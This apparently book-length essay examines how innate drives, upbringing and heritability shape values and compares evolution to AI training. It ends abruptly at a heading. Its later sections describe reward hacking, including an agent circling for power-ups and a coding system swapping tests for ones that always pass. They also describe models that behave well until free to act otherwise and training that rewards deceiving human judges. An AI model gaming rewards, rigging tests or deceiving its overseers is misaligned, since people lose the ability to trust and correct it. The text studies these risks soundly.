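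Experience can also weaken a fear that evolution may have made easy to learn. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* compares snake experts, firefighters and college students, and reports that people with more experience of snakes fear them less. Those who had been bitten were less afraid of snakes than the others, but no less afraid of other common objects of phobias. Part of this must be self-selection, since people who are terrified of snakes don't take jobs handling them. Even so, plenty of people live comfortably without the fear.

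### Genetic males raised as girls

Cloacal exstrophy is a rare birth defect of the whole pelvis. Genetic males who have it are born with a very small penis or none, although their exposure to male hormones in the womb is presumably normal. For about 25 years, many doctors advised parents to have these children surgically and legally reassigned as female and to raise them as girls. The doctors thought this was kindest, but it also created an unintended experiment, in which some children had the genes and prenatal hormones of a boy and the upbringing of a girl.

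Reiner and Gearhart (2004), in *Discordant sexual identity in some genetic males with cloacal exstrophy*, assessed all 16 genetic males in their clinic, at ages 5 to 16, and followed them for about three to eight years. Fourteen had been assigned female soon after birth, and the parents of the other two had refused.

| How the child was living | Assigned female (14) | Raised male (2) |
|---|---|---|
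| As male | 6 | 2 |
| As female | 5 | 0 |
| Unclear sexual identity | 3 | 0 |

Two of the three children whose identity was unclear had declared themselves male at some point, bringing the total to 8 of the 14. All 16 children, including the five living as girls, had moderate to marked interests and attitudes that the researchers considered typical of boys.

Eight out of 14 is 57 percent, but with so few children the underlying rate could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. Even a third would be far higher than the rate among girls in general. Reiner (2004) studied 29 children and found that nearly half of those assigned female had declared themselves male, as reported in *Psychosexual development in genetic males assigned female*. The two groups probably overlap, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. In a later series of 84 patients with cloacal exstrophy or other conditions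 affecting sexual development, 69 had grown up as girls. Of these, 32 were living as female and 29 as male. Four others refused to discuss the matter, and the parents of the remaining four rejected their child's declaration of being male. All 15 patients raised as boys were living as male, including two who were genetically female.

So upbringing did not determine gender identity by itself, and neither did biology, since a large share of the children raised as girls went on living as girls. Meyer-Bahlburg's literature review *Gender identity outcome in female-raised 46,XY persons* (2005) reaches the same conclusion. It covers cloacal exstrophy and two other conditions in which genetic males lack a penis, and it finds that patients have an increased chance of later asking to become male, but not one so high that prenatal hormones could fully determine gender identity.

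These children differ from other girls in more than their prenatal hormones. Their parents knew the history and may have treated them differently, perhaps without meaning to. They had serious medical problems and repeated contact with doctors, and they went without the hormones that boys' bodies produce after birth and at puberty. What the researchers counted as typically male interests also depends partly on what boys do in the society where the children lived. The studies also don't show where in the brain the hormones act. The hypothalamus is a reasonable candidate, given research on its role in mating in mice, but nobody examined it in these patients.

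Clinicians thought the evidence was strong enough to act on. According to *Updates on the Care of Cloacal Exstrophy*, a clinical review, one institution reassigned 54 percent of genetic males with the condition as female between 1985 and 1992, but 6 percent between 2001 and 2008. The review also reports significantly higher rates of depression in reassigned patients.

Sexual attraction seems to depend even less on upbringing. *Sexual Orientation, Controversy, and Science* (Bailey and colleagues, 2016) reports that in most Western surveys, fewer than 5 percent of people are mainly attracted to their own sex, and it finds no persuasive evidence that the rate has varied much across time or place. In a passage quoted by Identiversity's *A "near-perfect, quasi experiment"*, Bailey and colleagues describe genetic males who lost the penis in infancy, grew up as girls, and were attracted to women.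 If upbringing decided whom people are attracted to, most of these patients should have been attracted to men, as most women are.

There are very few such cases, and striking ones are more likely to be published. But the results all point the same way, despite about as thorough an attempt to change a child's social role as anyone has made. Attraction is closer to a drive than to a value, but it influences values, such as what people hope for from a marriage. Those values vary a great deal between societies, even though the underlying attraction seems not to.

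### Miller's argument from heritability

Twin studies can cover a much wider range of values. In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used them to criticise shard theory, an account of human values that Alex Turner had developed with Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science. Shard theory draws heavily on Byrnes's picture of the brain. On this account, people are born with crude reward circuitry and a mostly blank cortex, and their values are "shards", learned habits of thought and action that particular situations trigger. Miller thought this came too close to the old idea of the mind as a blank slate.

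His evidence rests on heritability, the share of the differences between people in some trait that goes with differences in their genes. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, genes are the likely reason. The simplest estimate is:

heritability = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)

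Suppose the correlation in religiousness is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations, or 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. Genes then explain all of the identical twins' resemblance, and the home they shared explains none of it. The other half of the variation comes from experiences the twins didn't share and from measurement error.

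Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49, with the shared home typically having a negligible effect. Another analysis put the heritability of personality at about 0.4. He argues that personality traits are partly values, since, for example, people high in agreeableness care more about compassion and people high in openness care more about new experiences. Abstract political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too.

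Concern for others follows the same pattern. In one study that Miller cites, the heritability of prosocial behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven, while the effect of the shared home fell. This suggests that children raised by the same parents can differ a good deal in how kind they are, partly because of their genes. It also fits Byrnes's view that people's social drives differ in strength, although it doesn't show that the circuit he proposes differs between people.

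Miller thought shard theory had particular trouble explaining why heritability often rises with age. If genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, he reasoned, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. Some heritable traits, such as how people vote or treat their children, can't appear until later in life. He also pointed to brain scans showing genetic influences on structure throughout the cortex, where shard theory says the circuits start out mostly random.

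### What heritability can't show

Heritability is easy to misread, even for people who know the statistics. It measures how much of the variation between people is genetic, so it doesn't explain what they have in common.

Four hypothetical people each have one score for how much they dislike pain and another for how much they like adventure. Everyone starts at 90 for pain and 50 for adventure. Genes and experience then raise or lower each person's scores.

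| Person | Pain: genes | Pain: experience | Pain: score | Adventure: genes | Adventure: experience | Adventure: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | +2 | 92 | +10 | +10 | 70 |
| Ben | 0 | −2 | 88 | +10 | −10 | 50 |
| Chloe | 0 | +2 | 92 | −10 | +10 | 50 |
| Dan | 0 | −2 | 88 | −10 | −10 | 30 |

Variance measures the spread of a set of scores as the average squared distance from the mean. The adventure scores have a variance of (20² + 0² + 0² + 20²) / 4 = 200. Their genetic part has a variance of 100, so the heritability is 100 / 200 = 0.5. The pain scores have a variance of 4, and their genetic part has a variance of 0, so the heritability is 0.

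Yet dislike of pain is the more innate of the two. Its 90 points are built in and the same for everyone, so they add nothing to the variance. In reality, a few people have genetic conditions that stop them feeling pain, so its heritability would be slightly above zero. But a purely learned behavior can also have near-zero heritability. For example, nearly every driver in a country stops at red lights because they learned to.

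Heritability can also change when the genes don't. If the four people had all had the same experiences, the variance for adventure would be 100, all of it genetic, and the heritability would be 1. If their experiences had differed twice as much, the variance would be 100 + 400 = 500 and the heritability 0.2. But if their whole culture glorified explorers and raised everyone's liking for adventure by 30 points, the scores would be 100, 80, 80 and 60, the variance would still be 200, and the heritability would still be 0.5. A twin study inside that culture couldn't detect the culture's effect, even though it would be the largest influence on how adventurous its people are.

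This limits Miller's finding about the shared home. Twin studies show that, within the populations studied, being raised in one ordinary family rather than another makes little difference to many values. They can't measure the effect of growing up in a society where revenge is a duty rather than one that abhors it, because both twins nearly always grow up in the same society.

High heritability also does not show that a value is built in. Height is strongly heritable, and coaches pick tall children for basketball, so a love of basketball would probably be heritable too, even if no gene directly affected how much people like the game.

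### Turner's and Byrnes's replies

Turner made a similar point about mathematics. Mathematical skill seems to be heritable, but our ancestors had no algebra, so evolution can't have put algebra into the brain. Genes might instead affect how well or how fast certain regions learn, and those regions might usually be the ones that end up doing mathematics. He expected similar explanations for heritable biases. Pope was surprised that anyone had read the theory as a blank-slate view. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory was about how genes influence values and ruled out only extreme genetic determinism.

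Miller had also argued that Turner's case against innate concepts would make evolution itself impossible. If genes can't find the idea of death in a grown brain, he said, they can't find the design of a spine or a heart in a grown body either. But genes can set out in advance where the parts of a heart go, which they can't do for a learned concept. Turner agreed that evolution can favour people who avoid dying, and was asking what it changes in the brain when it does.

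Miller replied that people's failure to imagine how a genome could code for a fear of death is no evidence that it can't. He pointed out that animals have thousands of adaptations for staying alive, such as the extra eyes jumping spiders use to watch for predators behind them. Turner doubted that these successes reveal much, since nobody notices the adaptations that evolution failed to produce. He imagined frogs that learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but can't see, hear or smell any sign of it. Evolution might never give such frogs an inborn fear of the undercurrent, and a biologist admiring their other defences wouldn't notice that this fear was missing.

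Turner's argument is logically stronger here, because Miller's examples involve things an animal can sense. But Miller is right that Turner hasn't shown the thing to be impossible, and Turner's own estimates have since changed a lot.

Byrnes, whose work shard theory drew on, replied that he finds twin studies compelling and often brings them up himself. He thinks people inherit somewhat different reward functions, and over the years each person finds the friends, work and beliefs that suit theirs. He imagined a woman, Alice, whose drives incline her towards authoritarian politics. As a sheltered child she holds no authoritarian views because she has never heard the arguments for them. By adulthood she has met many people and read widely, and the arguments appeal to her when she comes across them. This would explain why heritability rises with age. Some drives also change on a genetic timetable,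 as the sex drive does at puberty.

His theory already holds that genes determine the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which could account for the heritable differences in brain scans. He also thought Miller and the shard theorists meant different things by "values". Pope and Turner used the word for every particular thing someone likes, such as a brand of chocolate, a river or a neighbour. There can't be a separate gene for each of thousands of likings, although genes for taste help explain a liking for a brand of chocolate.

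The story about Alice explains the rise with age, but so far it's only a hypothesis. Byrnes said he didn't know what kind of reward function would draw someone to authoritarianism. Another commenter suggested that people may inherit different learning settings, such as how strong their curiosity is or how long their brains stay flexible. Twin studies alone can't tell these explanations apart, so the heritability of a value isn't evidence that innate reward circuitry produced it.

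Miller's evidence counts against any version of the shared-circuitry argument in which everyone is born with the same drives at the same strength. If genes help explain why one person is devout and another isn't, some of the machinery that produces values must differ between them. Byrnes can accept this, but then he can't claim that innate reward circuitry makes people's values uniform in any strict sense, only that it keeps most of them within a certain range.

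### What the circuits fix, bias and leave open

The circuits appear to fix very little beyond basic drives. Nearly everyone likes sweetness, dislikes pain and wants food when hungry, with or without teaching. The need for company is probably innate too, though the best evidence for this comes from rodents. For most males, attraction to women also seems to be innate, and it is the most complicated desire for which the evidence is this strong. Even then, the circuits fix only the desire, and people have always lived by rules that require them to resist some of their desires.

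Innate circuitry biases many traits without fixing them. A monkey learns to fear snakes more easily than flowers, but only if it sees a reason to. A genetically male child born with cloacal exstrophy and raised as a girl is far more likely than other girls to declare herself male, but may not. People's genes incline them to be more or less kind, religious or adventurous, but how they express these inclinations depends on whom they meet and what their society offers. For example, a religious person is unlikely to become a monk in a society without monasteries.

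Culture seems to decide most of the questions on which societies disagree, such as whether revenge is a duty, who can own what, and whether family comes before the group. No twin study or experiment of the kinds described here has tied any of these disagreements to an inborn difference between peoples, and the same drives could support different answers.

The values that nearly every society shares, such as helping one's family and returning favours, are the hardest to trace to either innate circuits or upbringing. They vary too little for twin studies to reveal much about where the shared part comes from, and nobody can raise children without families or favours to see whether they come to care about them anyway. Studying people who had an ordinary childhood but lack one of the social drives would be a better test, though Byrnes's evidence about them is so far mainly his impression of a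 few acquaintances.

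## Did evolution get the values it selected for?

Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it gave people substitute desires, such as those for sweetness and company, and few people try to have as many grandchildren as possible. Some people who worry about AI argue that evolution failed to keep these desires closely matched to reproduction, and that AI developers could fail in the same way.

### Two searches, one inside the other

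Researchers in reinforcement learning describe the evolution of drives as two-level optimisation, in which one search runs inside another. In the inner search, an animal learns by trial and error during its life, under a fixed reward function. The outer search runs over generations. Animals with different reward functions learn to behave differently, and the reward functions of those that leave more offspring become more common.

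Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a formal statement. It needs a learner A, with its particular senses, memory and learning rule, and a set R of reward functions that A could have. It also needs a range of environments, P, in which A might find itself, and a fitness function F, which gives a score to a whole life history h. The best reward function r* is then

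r* = the r in R that gives the highest average F(h)

where the average runs over environments drawn from P and over the lives that A might lead in them while learning from r.

r* doesn't have to resemble F. R includes a reward function that copies fitness, for example by giving a reward of 1 for each child and 0 for everything else, so r* can't do worse than that copy and may do much better. r* also depends on A, so two species in the same forest may need different drives because they learn differently. It depends on P too, so a reward function that is best in one range of environments can be a poor one elsewhere.

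### A ten-day life

Imagine an animal that lives for ten days. Each morning it goes either to a bush, where it finds one berry, or to a stream, where it finds no food. On the last day it lays one egg for every berry it has eaten. It keeps a reward estimate for each place, starting at 0, with a learning rate of 0.5 as in the earlier examples. It goes to the place with the higher estimate and chooses at random when the two are equal.

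Suppose the animal's reward function copies fitness, so that only the eggs bring reward. For ten days it gets no reward, so both estimates stay at 0 and it keeps choosing at random. On average, it eats five berries and lays five eggs. The reward of 5 comes too late to affect any of its choices.

Now suppose eating a berry brings a reward of 1. The first berry raises the estimate for the bush to 0.5, and from then on the animal goes there every day. On average it wastes about one day before finding that first berry (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on), so it eats about nine berries and lays about nine eggs. It leaves nearly twice as many offspring, even though its reward function has nothing to do with eggs.

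An animal that lived through hundreds of breeding seasons could learn from the eggs alone, because the seasons with more trips to the bush would end with more eggs. Singh, Lewis and colleagues agree in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a reward that copies fitness would be enough, given enough time, an unchanging environment and a suitable learning method. They also quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent that completely understood the world would do best by simply wanting as many descendants as possible, and that valuing eating and sex in their own right is useful only because real agents lack that understanding.

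### Evolving drives on a computer

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes the earliest well-known simulation of this kind. Its creatures lived in a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature inherited a small neural network, the evaluation network, which rated how good its current situation was and never changed during its life. A second small network, the action network, chose the creature's moves and learned from the ratings. If a move led to a situation with a higher rating, the creature became more likely to repeat it. Natural selection shaped the ratings, rather than a programmer, because creatures with unhelpful ratings died without passing them on.

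Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better at producing surviving populations than either was alone. But they published no statistical tests and left out many of the settings needed to repeat the work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of creature, each lasting up to 2,000 steps, to measure how long the populations took to die out.

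| Neural creatures with | Mean survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random wandering | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning and evolution together again did best, but they beat learning alone by only about 6 percent, and evolution without learning did worse than wandering at random. The averages slightly understate how long the better creatures lasted, because the researchers stopped 479 of the 4,000 runs with learning and evolution while they were still going. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of weighted rules. With learning alone, those creatures lasted 1,149 steps, longer than neural creatures that had both learning and evolution. In this small world, the design of the learner mattered at least as much as what it inherited.

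Singh, Lewis and Barto point out that Ackley and Littman evolved something closer to a reward estimate than to a reward function, because the inherited network rated situations directly. Their own experiments searched for the reward function and let each animal learn the estimate. One experiment produced something like thirst. A simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained 1 point of fitness for each step it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't directly add to fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty.

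Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best hunger-only function penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some reward functions kept the animal much better hydrated, but it spent so much time drinking that it didn't eat enough. The food and water were in different corners in different lives, so no reward function could have encoded where to go. The reward function encoded that water matters, which was true in every life, and the animal learned the route.

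In the 2010 experiments, a bird searched for worms, and it did very badly with a reward that copied fitness. The bird lived in a grid with three corridors, one of which had a worm at the end. It couldn't see the worm until it was standing on it, and whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves on the false assumption that it could currently observe everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before.

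| Reward function | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only, which copies fitness | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random moves | 60.5 |
| The best one found | 408.7 |

The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing whatever the bird hadn't done lately. When rewarded only for eating, the bird usually got stuck. The added reward for doing something different kept it checking the corridors in turn, which made up for its faulty model of the world.

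The result is weaker as an explanation of where curiosity comes from. Singh and colleagues decided in advance which features the reward could depend on, and they included novelty because they expected it to help. The search only had to set two weights. The result shows that selection would strongly favour curiosity in such a world if genes could supply it. It doesn't show whether they could, which is what Turner and his critics dispute for drives that depend on learned concepts.

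Leaving out a drive can be just as damaging. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, simulated creatures that decided when to mate. When their reward was based on energy, the creatures learned to lose interest in mating, presumably because it brought them no energy, so learning worked against evolution. Adding a built-in reward for mating solved the problem. Creatures that can't learn will go on mating by reflex, but good learners need a motive to keep mating. This fits an argument by Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, that an animal's motivation system has to evolve together with the behaviours it evaluates.

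### When does caring about others evolve?

A reward for helping others is harder to explain, since an animal that has it may lose out to one that doesn't. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* with two five-player computer games. In Cleanup, players get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who strip the orchard soon have nothing left to pick.

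Each player was a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward was its own earnings plus the output of a small reward network, which took every player's recent earnings as input. The researchers evolved the reward network over many games and compared several ways of selecting it.

Without a reward network, the players earned nothing in Cleanup. In Harvest the group earned 400, which is what it gets when everyone grabs apples as fast as possible. Giving each player a separate reward network, selected on that player's own earnings, made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest, because the networks tended to become selfish. But when all five players shared one reward network, which the researchers selected on the group's total earnings, they did about as well as players that earlier researchers had programmed by hand to dislike inequality. Separate networks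 also worked if cooperative players always played with other cooperative players.

The apples and the learning method were the same, so whether concern for others evolved depended on whose success counted and who played with whom. In Cleanup, the successful network simply made other players' earnings rewarding. Harvest seemed to require a more complicated network, perhaps because players there had to stop each other from taking too much. If human social drives evolved in a similar way, their details would reflect the particular problems our ancestors' groups had to solve.

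That result is far from showing that Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit evolved. Wang and colleagues gave every player perfect knowledge of what the others earned, while much of Byrnes's theory is about how innate circuits could get such information from a face or a voice. They also suggest that a shared reward network could represent a cultural norm, which can spread between groups without genetic change. On that interpretation, the result is evidence about upbringing as much as about inherited circuitry.

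### Programs that write reward functions

The outer search is useful to engineers because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) evolved reward functions as small programs and found some that taught a learner better than the obvious reward for the task. Sorg (2011) named the problem in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, which is about rewards for "bounded agents", meaning learners with limited abilities.

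Language models now write the candidate reward functions. In *R^2E* (2026), a model reads a description of a task and the code of the simulated world, then writes many reward functions. A separate program trains a learner with each one. The five that produce the best learners go into a pool, and after later rounds better ones replace the worst. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) also trains the language model, based on how learners perform after training on the rewards it wrote. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the development from the optimal-reward idea to systems in which one learner watches another and gives it extra rewards. The first learner is trained to raise the other's score on the real task.

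In all of these, the task score takes the place of fitness and the written reward takes the place of a drive. But the researchers have some advantages over natural selection. They can often read the reward function, because it is ordinary code, and they can choose the environments in which to test it. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a learner in some environments but chooses the reward according to how well the learner performs in others. Natural selection can't do this, because it acts only in environments where animals have actually lived.

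### Sugar, drugs and contraception

Drives can go wrong because a reward function that is best on average over P is not guaranteed to work well outside P. Our taste for sweetness, for example, evolved in environments without refined sugar.

Suppose the ten-day animal gets its reward from sweetness, and a berry still gives a reward of 1. Somebody plants a new bush whose fruit is twice as sweet but has no nourishment. One taste brings a reward of 2 and raises the estimate for the new bush from 0 to 1. The estimate for the old bush gets closer to 1 with every berry but never reaches it, so the animal goes to the new bush for the rest of its life. If it first tastes the new fruit on day four, it has eaten at most three berries, and it lays at most three eggs instead of nine. Its learning has worked perfectly. Any animal that tastes the fruit will prefer it from then on, so the preference is uniform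 and stable, but it no longer has much to do with laying eggs.

Chen and Macosko give an example from nature. Caribou migrate when the days reach a certain length, but the plants they eat start growing when it gets warm enough. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate by day length. For humans, Chen and Macosko list drives to eat rich food, save energy and win approval, and modern things that exploit them, such as processed sugar, addictive drugs, sedentary entertainment and social media. They also mention the view that this mismatch is a main contributor to anxiety and depression. That view is much harder to establish than the case of sugar, where the drive, the new product and the harm are all fairly clear.

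Contraception differs in that it doesn't deceive any drive. Sex is still as rewarding, but people worked out how it leads to children and found ways to have sex without conceiving. An animal that wanted descendants would have used the same knowledge to have more of them. People mostly wanted sex, and children at a time and in a number that suited them, so they used the knowledge to get that instead. If drives evolved to make up for ignorance, they can become less reliable at producing offspring as the ignorance goes away.

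Evolution's drives have not completely failed. There are more than eight billion people, and most parents love their children and go to great trouble for them. People often use contraception to have fewer children and look after each one better, which can be good for a family line. But very few people value reproduction as such, though they value many things that used to go along with it. For example, hardly any man tries to donate to as many sperm banks as will take him, even though he could have descendants this way with very little effort or expense.

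People don't simply value reward either. Plenty of people who have never taken heroin believe that it would feel wonderful and still don't want it. They turn down what may well be the largest reward available to them because of what they have learned to care about. So humans have two gaps, one between fitness and the reward function, and another between the reward function and what people come to value.

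### Is evolution a fair comparison for AI training?

Many AI safety researchers take this as a warning about training any learner by reward. Selection for reproduction produced humans who wanted other things, and the difference became obvious once they invented contraceptives and ice cream. Training an AI system similarly selects for reward, so the system may also come to want things that merely accompanied reward during training. It might then behave well until it is capable or free enough to get those things in some other way.

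A critic of Pope's made the point with squirrels. If you bred squirrels to reproduce and they did it very well, you would learn little about whether they would use birth control if they could invent it, because squirrels can't invent it. Similarly, you learn less than you might hope from an AI system's good behaviour if the system has never had a real opportunity to behave badly. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also means that good behaviour from present systems can't count for much against the worry. Anyone who accepts it needs other evidence, such as tests that give the system what looks like a real opportunity to behave badly.

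Reward hacking is the most familiar parallel in AI. Chen and Macosko compare eating refined sugar to what an AI system did in a boat-racing game, where it went round in circles collecting power-ups because that scored more than winning the race. *Reward Function Design* distinguishes failures like this, where the reward function itself is wrong, from failures where the learner's estimate of reward is wrong. A coding system that gets points for passing tests has the first problem if it can replace the tests with ones that always pass. The second can happen even when the reward function is right, because a learner that plans ahead generally uses its own estimate of reward, which can be wrong in situations unlike those in training. Sugar is a case of the first kind, since the innate signal itself treats it as good. Avoiding heroin is more like the second, though here the person is lucky that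 the estimate and the reward disagree.

Pope thinks the comparison with evolution is a bad one. He argues that evolution could only search over simple reward circuitry and make small changes to it between generations. It couldn't control what any particular person experienced or correct a child who learned the wrong thing from a reward. AI developers choose the training data and the reward for each action, and Pope and Nora Belrose go further and say that developers act as the system's reward circuitry. Training also adjusts the connections inside the network directly, whereas selection can only favour or eliminate whole animals. In Pope's view, people ended up using contraception because of features of evolution that AI training doesn't share, so their example is no guide to what training will do.

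Others have tried to repair the analogy by comparing evolution to the whole field of machine learning research, which tries out training methods over the years, and a human lifetime to a single training run. In this version, contraception parallels AI systems that disappoint their designers, and the heroin example parallels systems that come to value something other than their training reward. Someone on Pope's side of this exchange accepted that both mismatches would exist for AI, but expected them to be much smaller because developers can express their goals in far more detail than evolution could.

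The two sides also disagreed about how quickly each process gets feedback. If fitness means the number of someone's grandchildren, evolution's feedback takes about 50 years, while a large training run takes perhaps five months, so developers get feedback about 120 times faster. But evolution may need thousands of years to produce a noticeable new trait, which would make the gap far larger, and an AI system may do more thinking and learning in five months than a person does in a lifetime, which would make it smaller. Nobody has modelled this carefully, and the answer depends mostly on what one counts.

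Pope is right that developers have much more control than evolution had, and that control matters most for mistakes they can see. If they found that a system had a taste for some equivalent of refined sugar, they could change the reward and retrain it within months, while people still have the same sweet tooth as their ancestors. He is also right that nobody can estimate from the human case how likely a given training method is to go wrong, because one species with one history is too little evidence.

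But developers can choose rewards directly and still choose badly, as the people who trained the boat system did. Control also helps only with failures that appear while developers are looking, and failures can appear much later, as when contraception became possible long after selection had shaped human sexual drives. Pope's critics add that detailed feedback may become scarce when AI systems make long-term plans, because a single sentence or a move in a game is easier to judge than a strategy for the next year.

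Automatically written rewards weaken Pope's reply further. In a system such as *R^2E*, people choose the task score and a search chooses the reward, which is closer to what evolution did than his description suggests. Developers can still read the reward before using it and decide which worlds to test it in. The more of this they leave to the search, the more their position resembles evolution's.

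## What do language models have in place of innate reward circuitry?

A language model starts as a network with random connection strengths, and no part of it marks any event as good or bad. It is like the newborn cortex as Byrnes describes it, but without a hypothalamus. Its tendencies to act one way rather than another have to come from training, which developers carry out in stages. Some stages supply something roughly like an evolved prior, and others something roughly like a reward signal.

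### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and predicts each token, meaning a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. It gives every possible token a probability. The training method then penalises it according to the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

penalty = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, and if it gave 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. Gradient descent then works out which small change to each connection in the network would have reduced the penalty, and makes all those changes at once.

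In pretraining, the penalty for a poor prediction is the same whether the text is kind or cruel. A model that gives the next word of an insult a probability of 0.1 loses as much as one that gives the next word of an apology the same probability. The baby in the bell example turned towards sugar and away from bitterness because the tastes themselves were good or bad to it. Pretraining has no equivalent of taste, since it rewards only accurately predicting what people write.

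The model still learns a lot about what people want and approve of, because they write about it constantly and it learns to produce text like theirs. Byrnes (2023) argued in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that people imitate each other differently. Someone who copies a gesture has to turn what they saw into commands to their own muscles, and they do it because they want to. A pretrained model outputs whatever it expects to come next, and wanting plays no part. Byrnes says that for such a model, there is no clear difference between expecting the next token to be "a" and wanting it to be "a".

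Nora Belrose, an AI researcher and one of the two people Byrnes was criticising, replied that she didn't see why this mattered for safety, and denied that human brains separate beliefs from desires as cleanly as he claims. She has a point about people, who often believe what they would like to be true. But the difference does matter for values. A model fresh from pretraining imitates whoever seems to be writing, so it will continue a cruel speech about as readily as a kind one, and any decency it shows belongs to the character it is imitating.

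Pretraining therefore resembles an evolved prior more than a drive, because it comes before the rest of training and makes some later lessons easier to learn. But unlike an evolved prior, which exists before any experience, the biases a model has after pretraining come entirely from experience, mostly other people's.

### Examples and judgements

Developers next train the model on demonstrations, which are conversations in which an assistant answers the way they would like the model to answer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 2.15 million such conversations to train a set of small models. The penalty is the same as in pretraining and only the text is different, so the model learns to copy the assistant as it earlier learned to copy everyone else. Parents also give children examples to follow, but a child, unlike the model, has to care about the person setting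 the example.

After that, many developers train a reward model. People compare pairs of answers and say which one is better, and a second network learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The usual rule is

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73 percent of the time, and B to answer C 88 percent of the time. Scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C fit these preferences. They also predict that people would choose A over C about 95 percent of the time, although nobody has compared the two. The reward model can then score answers that no person has seen, and developers use those scores as the reward when they train the language model with reinforcement learning.

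The reward model is the part of the process most like innate reward circuitry, since it scores what the learner does and the learner changes accordingly, but it is even more like one of Byrnes's Thought Assessors, a learned circuit that predicts somebody's reaction. In his theory, though, the steering subsystem keeps correcting the Thought Assessor throughout life. Developers usually finish training the reward model before the language model learns from it and don't update it afterward, so the language model can exploit any mistakes it has picked up.

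Byrnes thinks people who hope a reward model captures human innate drives are confusing those drives with adult preferences. Adults compare the answers used to train the reward model, so it learns their preferences, which are related to innate drives but aren't the same. For example, he expects the innate drive behind laughter to involve certain hormone levels and little-studied signalling pathways in the hypothalamus, which look nothing like an adult's sense of humour. A reward model might learn roughly what adults find funny, but it would learn almost nothing about the hypothalamus.

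Byrnes calls this a narrow point and says he might even agree that reward models capture adult preferences well. For some purposes this could be an advantage, because adult preferences already include the fairness and tact that a newborn lacks, and the model doesn't have to go through a childhood to acquire them. The disadvantage appears when circumstances change. People with a drive to laugh will find new things funny, whereas a reward model has to extend old judgements to new cases without an underlying drive to guide it.

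Human judgements also go wrong when people miss errors in what they are judging. Sam Marks, another AI researcher, wrote a note agreeing with much of Belrose and Pope's work, including the claim that a model should be able to imitate human value judgements without great difficulty, but he worried about the reward. Suppose one answer is confident but contains a subtle error that nobody notices, and another admits to being unsure. If people score the confident answer higher, training will favour it, even with a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly. Marks added that training can favour deceiving the judges only once a model is good enough to deceive them, so the problem could appear quite suddenly as models improve.

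Marks also described a model that learns from its pretraining text that a thumbs-up button decides its reward. As long as people press the button whenever they are happy, a model that cares about the button earns the same reward as one that cares about the people, so training doesn't favor either. He thought it wasn't obvious whether a model would end up caring about the button or the people, since both ideas are simple for a system that knows a lot about the world. He mentioned addiction as a reason not to be reassured by the human case.

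Developers can also leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the language model itself to make the answer people preferred more likely relative to the one they rejected. Tice and colleagues used this method to train their models on 270,000 such pairs. A system trained this way never has anything corresponding to a separate source of reward, though its training still depends on the same kind of adult judgement.

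### Principles in writing

A developer can also write down how a model should behave. In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers and rewrites them to fit a list of principles, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and those judgements help train a reward model. Anthropic publishes the constitution it uses for its Claude models.

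Developers write the principles for a model that has finished pretraining and already has a concept of honesty. They can refer to that concept with the word "honesty", without having to find the connections that encode it. Genes can't do this, if Turner is right that a genome has no way to point to a learned concept.

This doesn't guarantee that the model will be honest. The judging model may interpret a principle slightly differently from the people who wrote it. A constitution also affects the model only through the training that uses it, much as a moral code affects only people who have some reason to follow it. In Byrnes's theory, that reason comes from Approval Reward, which makes even imagining a friend's contempt unpleasant. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he says that today's language models have something like Approval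 Reward too. The obvious candidates for its source are human text and training on human approval.

### Rewards for finishing a task

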